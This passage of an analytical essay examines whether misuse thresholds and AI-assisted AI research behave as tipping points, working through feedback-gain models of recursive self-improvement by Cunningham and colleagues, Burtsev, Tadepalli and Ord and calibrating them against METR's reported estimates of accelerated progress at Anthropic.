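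Released model weights are different again. Once a developer has published them and others have downloaded them, it cannot get them back. Take the model that raises the success rate from 1% to 3%, and so adds two expected successes a year. If the developer runs the model on its own computers and withdraws it after six months, the total is one extra success. If it has published the weights and nothing else changes, the total is 20 after ten years. That is much worse, but the total grows in a straight line, because no success makes the next one more likely. People can pass copies on to each other, which widens access without making the model more capable. (AI systems that copy themselves raise a separate question.)

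Irreversibility alone does not make a tipping point, because it would meet the fourth test for an AI threshold but not the first, which requires a feedback loop. It is still a strong reason for caution. One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR, proposes running such trials about twice a year, arguing that a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if a company can tighten its safeguards afterwards. The proposal does not cover releases that nobody can roll back. Even after such a release, the harm need not be permanent, since better defences could bring the success rate back down to 1% while the weights remain in circulation.

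### Ability as an outside pressure

There is still a good argument for calling certain misuse thresholds tipping points. In the fishery, the harvest rate doesn't feed its own growth either. The feedback loop is in the fish stock, and fishing is the outside pressure that brings the loop's gain to one. A model's ability could put the same kind of pressure on a feedback loop in crime or in a rivalry between states. On this view, the third step of the argument is true of most misuse but doesn't rule out tipping points, because a threshold can be a tipping point for society without being one for AI.

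This reply is correct but limited. If a certain level of ability raises a criminal business's gain from 0.9 to 1.2, that level is a tipping point for the business, and setting the threshold elsewhere would ignore a fact about the system. But calling an actual threshold a tipping point requires identifying the loop and estimating the ability at which its gain reaches one. OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions for weapons and cyberattack contain no such estimate. OpenAI's High level for cyberattack comes closest because it concerns the number of attacks, but an attack can become much easier to repeat without bringing in enough money to fund the next one.

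A tipping point of this kind would also depend on much more than the model. In the example above, the critical success rate was 3.33% because criminals reinvested half of their takings. If the police seized enough money to cut that share to a quarter, the critical rate would double to 6.67%, and the same model, with its 4% success rate, would give the business a gain of 0.6.

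## When does AI research done by AI become self-amplifying?

AI companies already use their models to write code, run experiments and suggest changes to the next model. The best-known argument that this could run away dates from 1965 (some references say 1966). It comes from the statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). The central passage, which Ord (2026) quotes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, has four steps:

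1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass every person at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. "There would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

The fourth step doesn't follow from the third. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. Or suppose each machine is 10% better than the last but takes twice as long to design. If the first design takes a year, the tenth takes 512 years. Good's argument also needs the premise that better machines find improvements faster than the improvements become harder to find.

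People usually call this process recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about what that means. In a research note for METR, the economists Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham point out that some writers use the term for any feedback from AI to its own improvement. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for research that runs without people. Whitfill and Cunningham prefer to ask how strong the feedback is and whether it is enough for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up even when outside inputs such as staff and computing power stay fixed.

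### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. The model's main quantity is algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which doubles when a developer can train an equally good AI system with half the computing power. By one measure, training a system to the standard of GPT-2 took 700 times less computing power in 2026 than in 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2.

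The growth rate of *A* is the amount researchers add to it each year, divided by *A*. Acceleration means that this growth rate rises as *A* rises.

Existing efficiency directly affects how many new improvements researchers find each year. Past discoveries give them better tools but also use up the easiest ideas. An elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input, measures the net effect. If this direct elasticity is 0.2, 1% more efficiency brings 0.2% more improvements a year. Because efficiency itself is now 1% higher, its growth rate falls by about 0.8%. With a fixed staff, the growth rate rises only if the elasticity is above one. Cunningham and colleagues note that it is well below one in industries from farming to semiconductors, so steady growth there has required more and more researchers.

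AI gives efficiency another way to affect research. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same computing power, and a more capable model helps to find the next improvements. Suppose that 1% more efficiency raises capability by 1.2%, and that each 1% of extra capability raises the rate of new improvements by 0.5%. Then 1% more efficiency adds 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6% to the rate of new improvements by way of AI. The direct effect adds 0.2%, for a total of 0.8%. Acceleration is self-sustaining when this total is above 1%, so the condition is

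direct elasticity + (response of improvements to capability × response of capability to efficiency) > 1

With the numbers above, the sum is 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.8, and growth slows over time. If AI becomes more useful to researchers, so that 1% more capability brings 0.8% more improvements, the sum is 0.2 + 0.8 × 1.2 = 1.16, and growth accelerates. The table assumes that in both cases the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months and staff and computing power stay constant.

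| Doubling of efficiency | Months it takes if the sum is 0.8 | Months it takes if the sum is 1.16 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Second | 13.8 | 10.7 |
| Fifth | 20.9 | 7.7 |
| Tenth | 41.8 | 4.4 |

Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, take 20 years in one case and 6.4 years in the other. But even below the critical point, feedback greatly speeds up progress. Without help from AI, the sum would be 0.2 and the tenth doubling alone would take 147 years.

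The response of new improvements to capability is the hardest part to measure. Cunningham and colleagues therefore divide it in two by introducing research effort, which combines human researchers, AI systems doing research and computing power for experiments. More capable AI raises research effort, and more effort produces more improvements. They also rearrange the condition so that it becomes a product of three terms:

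return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research is the response of improvements to effort, divided by one minus the direct elasticity. It is the number of times efficiency doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research effort, so it can be estimated from historical data by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. If 1% more effort brings 0.8% more improvements and the direct elasticity is 0.2, the return to research is 0.8 / 0.8 = 1. In the fading case above, effort must then rise by 0.625% for each 1% of capability, and the product is 1 × 0.625 × 1.2 = 0.75. In the accelerating case, effort rises by a full 1%, and the product is 1.2.

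How capability is scored doesn't matter, as long as both elasticities use the same score. Squaring every score would double the response of capability to efficiency and halve the response of effort to capability, so their product would stay the same. In Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration, AI research is currently below the critical point, but the feedback is getting stronger.

### The same critical point as a reproduction number

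Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks whether a small improvement in AI's research ability leads to a larger or a smaller one after the next development cycle. The answer depends on what he calls the recursive reproduction number:

R_AI = χ*a* / σ

- *a* is how strongly a rise in AI's research ability would increase later research productivity if nothing were lost on the way.
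- χ (chi) is the fraction of that potential, between 0 and 1, that makes it through testing, training and deployment into a successor model.
- σ (sigma) is how quickly research gets harder as ability rises.

Suppose *a* is 2, χ is 0.3 and σ is 0.8, and a lucky discovery puts a laboratory's AI one small unit ahead of where it would have been. Faster research then pushes its successor ahead with a strength of χ*a* = 0.6 for each unit of the original lead. But the successor faces harder problems, which pull it back with a strength of 0.8 for each unit of its own lead. The two effects balance when the successor is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 units ahead. This ratio is R_AI, the gain of the loop, so here the lead shrinks by a quarter with each successor.

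If the laboratory gets better at checking and using AI-written research, χ might rise to 0.48. R_AI would then be 0.96 / 0.8 = 1.2 and the lead would grow, even though the model is no more capable. Burtsev stresses that χ describes the whole development process. A laboratory can keep many people involved and still have a high χ if they evaluate AI's contributions efficiently, while a very autonomous system has a low χ if its results fail evaluation.

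These results, 0.75 and 1.2, match the two products from the rearranged condition, and not by coincidence. Let ability be the natural logarithm of efficiency. This is close to Burtsev's measure, which is based on the logarithm of the fall in the cost of completing a fixed set of research tasks. A rise of 0.01 in ability is then a rise of about 1% in efficiency, and ability rises at a rate equal to the growth rate of efficiency.

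Here *D* is the direct elasticity and *P* is the product of the elasticities round the loop. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, 1% more efficiency changes the growth rate by *D* + *P* − 1 percent, or *P* − (1 − *D*). In Burtsev's model without delay, it changes the growth rate by χ*a* − σ percent, so the two models match if χ*a* is *P* and σ is 1 − *D*. The sum *D* + *P* and the ratio *P* / (1 − *D*) usually differ, but they are always on the same side of one. In the example, *P* is 0.6 and 1 − *D* is 0.8, so the sum is 0.8 and the ratio is 0.75.

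Whether progress counts as "acceleration" still depends on the scale. When efficiency doubles every year, it grows exponentially, but its logarithm rises in a straight line. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks linear in Elo ratings and exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Both conditions concern whether the growth rate of efficiency rises. Requiring the percentage growth rate of its logarithm to rise would be a much stricter test.

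### What the critical point does not depend on

Neither condition refers to a particular level of ability. Burtsev illustrates this with simulations in which ability starts at 0 today and can reach at most 1 with current methods. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across economically or scientifically important tasks, at 0.5, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning substantially greater performance, at 0.8. Without feedback, AGI arrives after 24 years, a figure he chose to roughly match expert surveys. He then varies only the strength of the feedback, *a*.

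| Feedback strength *a* | R_AI when ability is 0.2 | Years until AGI | Further years until ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Nobody has measured most of the inputs, so the dates are not forecasts. But the simulations show that the loop's critical point doesn't fall at one fixed level of ability. At an ability of 0.2, the loop is far below its critical point in one simulation and far above it in another. With *a* at 6, R_AI is already 1.5 at the start, so a capability threshold at 0.2 would come too late. With *a* at 0.5, R_AI never gets near 1, though the feedback still brings ASI forward by about 22 years.

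General ability is an even poorer guide, since the loop needs only the abilities that help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues separate these "narrow" capabilities from the "broad" ones that affect the rest of the economy. An AI system could become very good at improving algorithms, a task whose results a computer can quickly check, while remaining mediocre at most jobs. Algorithmic progress could then accelerate with little sign of it in economic output.

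In Burtsev's basic model, extra spending does not affect the critical point. It speeds up research, so AI's contributions feed back into research sooner, but the laboratory also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Both effects increase in the same proportion, so R_AI does not change.

Suppose R_AI is 1.2, σ is 0.8 and an improvement takes six months to lead to better research. If efficiency grows 2.7-fold a year, a small lead then takes about 6.4 years to double. Tripling the pace of research cuts this to 3.4 years. No amount of spending can bring it below 1.9 years unless the six-month delay also gets shorter, because each cycle multiplies the lead by at most 1.2. If R_AI is 0.75, every small lead fades even if a laboratory triples its pace of research.

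This independence holds only in the basic model. Burtsev acknowledges that more computing power could strengthen the feedback, help more improvements reach the next model, or shorten the cycle. A company's total budget doesn't show whether its spending changes how research works or simply adds to the effort.

Full automation of research may sound like the obvious critical point, but it isn't sufficient. Ord describes a calculation from a model by Tom Davidson and colleagues, in which AI does all the research on a fixed amount of computing power. Doubling efficiency doubles the amount of AI labour. But twice the labour usually brings less than twice the progress, because researchers duplicate each other's work, so progress rises with labour to the power λ (lambda), which is at most 1. Ideas also get harder to find, which gives existing efficiency a direct elasticity of 1 − β (beta). The total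 elasticity is

1 + λ − β

The total, 1 + λ − β, is above one only if λ is larger than β. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.8, the total is 0.7, and growth fades even though AI does all the research. If λ stays at 0.5 and β is 0.4, the total is 1.1 and growth accelerates.

Full automation isn't necessary either. The earlier example with a sum of 1.16 still included a fixed human staff. AI could therefore meet the part of Anthropic's research threshold about replacing the whole staff well after the critical point or well before it.

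### Laboratories that speed each other up

A laboratory also benefits from its competitors' progress, because it can read their papers, hire their staff and use their models. Burtsev shows that several laboratories can together be above the critical point even when each alone is below it.

Suppose there are two laboratories, and a small improvement of one unit at either leads to a further 0.7 units at the same laboratory in the next cycle and 0.4 units at the other. Alone, each laboratory has a gain of 0.7, so an improvement of one unit shrinks to 0.49 after two cycles and 0.34 after three. With the exchange between them, the combined gain is 1.1, so the same improvement grows to a total of 1.21 units across both laboratories after two cycles and 1.33 after three.

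| Cycle | Extra ability at laboratory A | Extra ability at laboratory B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 1.33 |

The joint gain is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. With more laboratories or unequal exchanges, the calculation requires a table of how much each laboratory contributes to every other. The joint gain is then the table's spectral radius, the factor by which the whole pattern eventually grows each cycle.

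A company that measured only how much its own models help its own staff would get 0.7 and conclude that the loop was safely below its critical point. Reducing the exchange between the two laboratories from 0.4 to 0.2 would lower the joint gain to 0.9, without either laboratory doing less research. This somewhat supports Anthropic's claim that publishing details of its speedup could help others go faster.

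Burtsev's simulations also compare open exchange with competitive spending. In one, three actors share improvements freely but put in 20% less research effort than in his reference case. They reach AGI after 9.8 years and ASI 2.8 years later. In another, rival blocs put in 20% more effort than the reference case but learn from each other more slowly and unevenly. They reach AGI after 9.0 years but take about 4.5 more years to reach ASI. The inputs are again invented, but the comparison shows that more research effort need not mean stronger feedback.

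### More kinds of work, or cheaper work

The response of research effort to AI capability combines two different kinds of progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models them separately. AI can become able to do a larger share of the tasks in AI research, or it can do the tasks it already does more cheaply, so that the same computing power supplies more AI labour. He calls the first capability and the second efficiency. (This is the efficiency of running models, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' *A* concerns training them.)

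Research tasks complement each other, so a thousand extra programmers help little if nobody can decide which experiments are worth running. Tadepalli objects to simpler models because they imply that enough first-year computer science students could outdo a leading AI researcher. His model therefore allows only limited substitution between tasks.

The table uses his formula with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, meaning that plenty of one kind of work only partly makes up for a shortage of another. The table gives total research effort as a multiple of what the human staff could do alone.

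| Share of research tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times the human staff | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 11 | 55 | 93 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 926 |

The speedup from cheaper AI work alone eventually stalls because the tasks that still need people limit the overall pace of research. Economists call this the Baumol effect. If AI can do half of the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, and abundant AI work partly makes up for the shortage of human work. Even then, research effort can never exceed 4 times the human level, however cheap AI becomes.

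Automating more kinds of work also stops helping much if the supply of AI labour doesn't grow. If AI labour is fixed at 10 times that of the human staff, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% brings almost no gain, because the laboratory is spreading the same AI labour over more tasks. Total effort cannot exceed 11 times what the human staff supply alone.

For acceleration that lasts, both kinds of progress must outpace the rising difficulty of ideas. Suppose that a 1% advance in AI technology raises the amount of AI labour from each unit of computing power by η percent (eta) and shrinks the share of tasks only humans can do by μ percent (mu). Write *s* for the elasticity of substitution, and let λ and β again stand for duplicated work and harder ideas. Tadepalli's two conditions are

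λη / β > 1 and λμ / ((1 − *s*)β) > 1

The smaller of the two numbers determines what happens in the long run. For example, if λ and β are both 0.8, *s* is 0.5, η is 1.2 and μ is 0.3, the numbers are 1.2 and 0.6, so progress eventually slows. If μ is 0.6 instead, both numbers are 1.2 and progress accelerates. Each doubling of the technology level then automates about a third of the remaining human-only tasks. Growth can therefore accelerate without end in this model even though research is never fully automated.

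The table also shows how an early measurement can mislead. When AI can do 90% of the tasks and AI labour is 10 times the human staff, 1% more AI labour adds 0.89% to research effort. At 100 times the staff it adds 0.45%, and at 1,000 times it adds 0.07%. A laboratory that measured this response early could find the loop above its critical point, but the loop could later fall below that point if the share of tasks AI can do did not keep up with the growth in AI labour.

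Tadepalli's model leaves out computing power for experiments and training, so it covers only whether AI labour can replace human labour. It also treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any human as merely a cheaper way of doing that task. His estimates suggest that cheaper work is more likely than new kinds of work to be the bottleneck.

### How long each trip takes

In the example with a sum of 1.16, each doubling takes about a tenth less time than the one before, so an infinite number of doublings would fit into 9.5 years and efficiency would become infinite. Ord calls this singular growth and argues that it mostly comes from treating the feedback as instantaneous.

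Real feedback takes time, since someone or something has to design, train and test the next model. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. Suppose ability starts at 1 and each generation adds the square of the current value. The sequence is 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. Ability grows far faster than exponentially but is still finite after any number of generations. If the same feedback acted continuously, ability would become infinite by the end of the first generation.

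Ord proves that singular growth in such step-by-step models requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough. An example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff meets this requirement. AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings take four years in total. But if no doubling can take less than a month, growth settles at one doubling a month.

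That would still be about 4,000-fold growth a year, so ruling out infinite growth is not very reassuring. Ord himself warns that even a constant tenfold speedup would put a decade of progress into each year. A mandatory wait, such as Anthropic's 14 days, sets a minimum generation time, which rules out singular growth but not rapid compounding.

Ord also argues that an elasticity measured over some period can't settle whether an explosion is under way, whether it is above or below one. Whether growth becomes singular depends on the whole future relationship between ability and progress, which might weaken or strengthen. Cunningham and colleagues agree that their elasticities may change, and they don't claim that acceleration at one moment will continue. The condition can show that small improvements are compounding now, but not how far they will go. Ord considers measured elasticities useful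 but limited evidence, particularly close to one, where small errors change the answer. He recommends also tracking how the elasticity changes and how short the generation time could become, and suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their current generation times.

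## How strong is the feedback in AI research today?

AI progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as it was before late 2025, and the company's own use of AI is probably the main reason. A twofold speed-up is possible with a gain above or below one, so it doesn't show whether the feedback has passed its critical point. It also doesn't show how much the speed-up increases from one year or model generation to the next.

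### Why a gain of one half can double progress

Staff and computing power at AI companies are still growing quickly, which would keep AI improving even without feedback. Feedback multiplies the effect of this growth. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, if the gain *g* stays constant below one and these outside inputs keep growing steadily, progress ends up 1 / (1 − *g*) times as fast as it would be without feedback. A gain of 0.5 therefore doubles the speed of progress for as long as the inputs keep growing.

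In Anthropic's example of doubled progress, the yearly improvement rises from ninefold to 81-fold. A feedback gain of 0.5 could produce this if computing power still tripled each year and algorithms became 27 times as efficient instead of three times. While staff and computing power are still growing, a gain of 0.5 can look the same as a gain of 1.2. If that growth stopped and the direct elasticity were 0.2, as in the earlier examples, a gain of 0.5 would let the pace of efficiency gains drop from 27-fold a year to about 4-fold after one year and 2.5-fold after two. With a gain of 1.2 and the same starting pace, it would pass 100-fold a year in under seven months.

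A rising speed-up factor doesn't show that the gain is above one either. The factor can rise for several generations with a gain well below one, and it also rises if a company starts to expand its staff or computing power faster than before. To estimate the gain from the factor alone, researchers would need at least three readings, so they could compare one rise with the next, and a way to subtract the effect of such outside inputs.

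### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on the speed-up factor comes from METR, which published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November 2026. One reviewed the company's August risk report. For the other, METR's researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October to assess whether progress had sped up and how much of the change came from AI. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, although AI companies give it access to their models.

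METR got most of the data it asked for. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's list, which includes the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms over time, staff numbers, computing power used for training, spending on AI agents, surveys and the amount of code staff produced. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, but these excluded the most sensitive topics.

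Its main published measurement uses a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each AI model. Anthropic calculates its own version, AECI, which includes models it hasn't released. Using these scores, METR estimates that progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In the past year, Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks as it had between October 2023 and October 2025.

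The unreleased models considerably affect METR's estimated speed-up factor of 1.9. The Indian Express lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October. The safety report for Claude Haiku 5.5, which didn't include the newest models, had put the factor at 1.7. Six weeks before METR's report, the safety report for Claude Opus 5.5 had given a figure of at least 1.5. METR attributes the increase from 1.7 to 1.9 to the additional models in its data, so this increase doesn't measure how fast the factor is growing.

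METR's overall judgement is more cautious than the confidence interval. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. Members of the team disagreed. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate how much more useful AI has become for other tasks. The earlier pace may also have been unusually slow, which would make a normal pace look like an acceleration.

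Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's highly uncertain estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that share applies to the 0.9 excess over the old pace, AI contributed 0.72, and the factor would have been about 1.2 without it. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power does not explain the acceleration. It thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the speedup began, and that AI's contribution has grown since.

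Cotra points out that nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check how METR reached the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted the reasoning. There is little public evidence to support it. Interviews and surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace of research, and staff told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant and makes few contributions entirely on its own. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the full report of about 100 pages, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its conclusions and say where they depended on the removed evidence, but it admits that readers have to trust its judgement more than they should.

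Anyone can follow how a benchmark index leads to the finding's figure of 1.9, but its claim about causes depends on trusting a careful outside group whose own members were unsure how to read the data. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish was no more precise. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, he wrote that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the company's research.

### What the companies measure themselves

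*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects some of the figures that Anthropic and OpenAI publish on how much of their research AI does. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

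The share of research work that AI does is not a direct measure of how much it speeds up research. If research were a fixed list of tasks and AI did 26% of the work without adding any time, people would finish the rest in 74% of the original time, a speedup of 1.35 times. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with the tasks that people still do. It could also be smaller, because the tasks AI takes over first may not be the ones that were slowing research down. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extends the trend to near-full automation by the end of 2027, but full automation can come either before or after the critical point.

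The amount of code is a little more informative. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what this implies for a researcher's total output. Coding is only part of the job, so eight times the code does not mean eight times the research. But if each line is as good and as concise as before, he finds that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output in every standard economic model he tried. This result depends mostly on the assumption about quality, which may not hold because AI could easily write three lines where a person would write one. Kwa presents the result as his own opinion and notes that colleagues disagree.

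Staff give much higher numbers when asked directly. A METR survey of technical workers in May found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic staff reported roughly 4 times in the April safety report for Claude Mythos Preview. By October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported about 12 times on average, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

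METR treated the October answers as very weak evidence because they came from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, and people put little effort into answering. METR had also criticised the coarse questions and framing of the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, citing its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers about productivity. People may count how quickly AI finishes a task but forget the time they spend checking the result, or they may count tasks they wouldn't have done without AI.

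Even an accurate answer would have to be converted into a figure for overall progress, which doesn't depend only on how fast researchers work. Cotra's reasoning gives a rough method. She assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally in finding better algorithms, so researchers who work nine times as fast improve algorithms three times as fast (the square root of nine). If better algorithms supplied half of progress and growing computing power for training supplied the other half, and that computing power still grows at the same rate, overall progress is (1 + 3) / 2 = 2 times as fast.

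| Researchers' speed | Where the figure comes from | Pace of algorithmic progress | Pace of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Kwa's lower limit | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | Survey in the Mythos Preview report | 2.0 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | Needed for a doubling | 3.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 12 times | October polls | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

The table doesn't account for new ideas getting harder to find, which would lower the last column. It shows that a company can truthfully report both a twelvefold boost and a doubling of progress. It also shows that Kwa's cautious figure is much too low to account for METR's 1.9, so either researchers have sped up by considerably more than his lower limit or something else contributed.

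In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This is strong evidence that OpenAI finds its models useful. But it measures an input to research, and no comparable figure shows how much faster the research produced results.

Comparisons between AI and human researchers are mixed. According to Anthropic figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of cases in April 2026, compared with 50% for the 2025 Claude models. Models also generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but they seldom solve the hardest debugging problems. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

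### Where the 15% and the 9% come from

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most explicit attempt to compare the feedback loop in AI research with its critical point. In their model, the loop passes that point if the return to research, times the response of research effort to capability, times the response of capability to efficiency, is greater than one, but they can estimate only two of these three factors.

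One analysis sets the return to research at 1, meaning that each doubling of research effort has gone with one doubling of algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have research staff and computing power for experiments.

The estimate of how much capability rises with efficiency is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Models' scores rise by about 6.5 points per natural-log unit of training computing power, or about 4.5 points per doubling. The estimate assumes that doubling efficiency has the same effect, so one point corresponds to roughly 15% more efficiency.

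The missing number is how much one more point raises research effort, and the condition shows how large it has to be:

1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

To reach the critical point, a one-point gain in score that is worth 15% more efficiency must help researchers find at least another 15%. With a return of 1, that takes 15% more research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at the critical point if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

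The estimate of the actual value is based on the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, estimates of AI's benefit to engineers were not clearly above zero, and one influential study found that AI made them less productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and by the time of the Mythos Preview report, staff estimated that their productivity boost was fourfold. A fourfold increase over 16 points is compound growth of about 9% per point. Since ln(4) / 16 is 0.087, the gain is 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56.

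Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold boost is very probably too high, which would make the true gain lower. The boost also applies only to people's work, which is one part of research effort. If labour counts for half, as Cotra assumes, effort has only doubled, one point adds about 4%, and the gain is 0.28. The calculation takes the boost from a survey about one model and the score from a different model.

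An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise, so the feedback today may be stronger than the average. If the first eight points each added 5% to research effort, the last eight must have added about 13% each to reach a factor of four, and 13% is close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect per point to rise in this way, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

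The return to research is just as uncertain. Published estimates of yearly growth in efficiency range from 1.5-fold at small scale to tenfold for the whole training process, with an estimate of 2.5-fold for the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues, who call the return *r*, report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 across three subfields of AI research. The table keeps everything else in the calibration the same, including the fourfold boost.

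| Return to research | Basis | Extra research effort needed per point | Gain if one point brings 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 18% | 0.47 |
| 1.0 | Cunningham and colleagues | 15% | 0.56 |
| 1.2 | Low estimate in Chan and colleagues | 13% | 0.68 |
| 1.9 | High estimate in Chan and colleagues | 8% | 1.07 |
| 2.1 | Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 1.18 |

At the high end of published estimates, the same 9% would already put the loop above its critical point. But that requires both a high return and a boost as large as users reported, which is probably an exaggeration. If research effort has only doubled, every gain in the last column halves, and the highest falls to 0.59. So a gain below one is the better guess for the period the calibration covers, though not by a wide margin.

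A second method, which doesn't rely on surveys, suggests a weaker loop. It infers AI's contribution from the share of research spending that goes to running AI, because a company that spends sensibly will spend more on whatever contributes more. Estimates from 2023 imply that one more point on the index is worth as much as running about 16% to 35% more copies of the AI. At 35%, running AI would have to take about half of all research spending before the loop reached its critical point, and at 16% even all of it would not quite be enough. No company publishes this share, and the 2023 estimates may be too old to apply to today's coding agents.

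A randomised trial would help most. It would give some researchers a slightly better model, leave others with the old one, and directly measure the missing number, which is how much more research the first group completes. Existing studies mostly compare people who have AI with people who have none, which doesn't show how much a slightly better model helps.

### Whether METR's findings change the estimate

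METR published a speed-up factor, not a gain, but we can roughly convert one to the other with the formula 1 / (1 − *g*). A factor of 1.9 corresponds to a gain of 0.47, and the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 corresponds to gains between 0.33 and 0.64. If only 80% of the acceleration comes from AI, progress is about 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the gain falls to 0.38. All of these gains are below one and not far from the 0.56 in the calibration that Cunningham and colleagues published in September, before METR's report came out.

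The agreement is encouraging, but the conversion assumes that the factor has settled, and it may not have. If the gain passed one last spring, the factor would have been passing two in October and still rising, and METR would have measured the same 1.9.

The October polls are harder to reconcile with the 9% figure. A twelvefold boost over the same 16 points would be 15.5% per point, almost exactly the threshold. But Anthropic's best internal model presumably scores higher than Opus 4.8, so the boost would be spread over more points and the average would be lower. The latest step could still be above the threshold. Staff reported twice the boost they had reported with Mythos 5, and a doubling exceeds 15% per point if the two models are less than about 4.5 points apart. If they are eight points apart, the increase is again 9% per point. These calculations all assume that the polls are accurate,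 and METR hardly trusted them.

METR's findings could also change the estimated return to research, and with it the 15% threshold. Suppose efficiency at Anthropic now grows three times as fast as before. If research effort also grows three times as fast, the return is still 1. If effort grows only twice as fast, the return is 1.5 and the threshold drops to about 10%. METR saw data on efficiency, staff numbers and spending on AI agents, which are close to what Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish. The public version of the report doesn't include enough of this data to redo the calculation.

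### Four readings of the evidence

Cotra draws the most alarming conclusion. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She pictures researchers who already have the equivalent of ten days for every day that passes outside, and expects this boost to grow as models improve. She notes that her tenfold figure is close to the staff's own estimate of twelvefold, though that estimate is weak support given how the staff produced it.

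Cotra's extrapolation is conditional. By her own account, ideas get harder to find as research speeds up, so the boost from AI has to keep growing just to hold progress at twice the old pace. By the conversion above, going from twice to four times the old pace would need algorithms to improve seven times as fast and researchers to work about 49 times as fast, even before ideas get any harder. That isn't impossible if the boost really doubled within a few months. But Cotra would have to show that each increase in capability now speeds up researchers enough to offset the growing difficulty of progress, and she can't show that from a single doubling.

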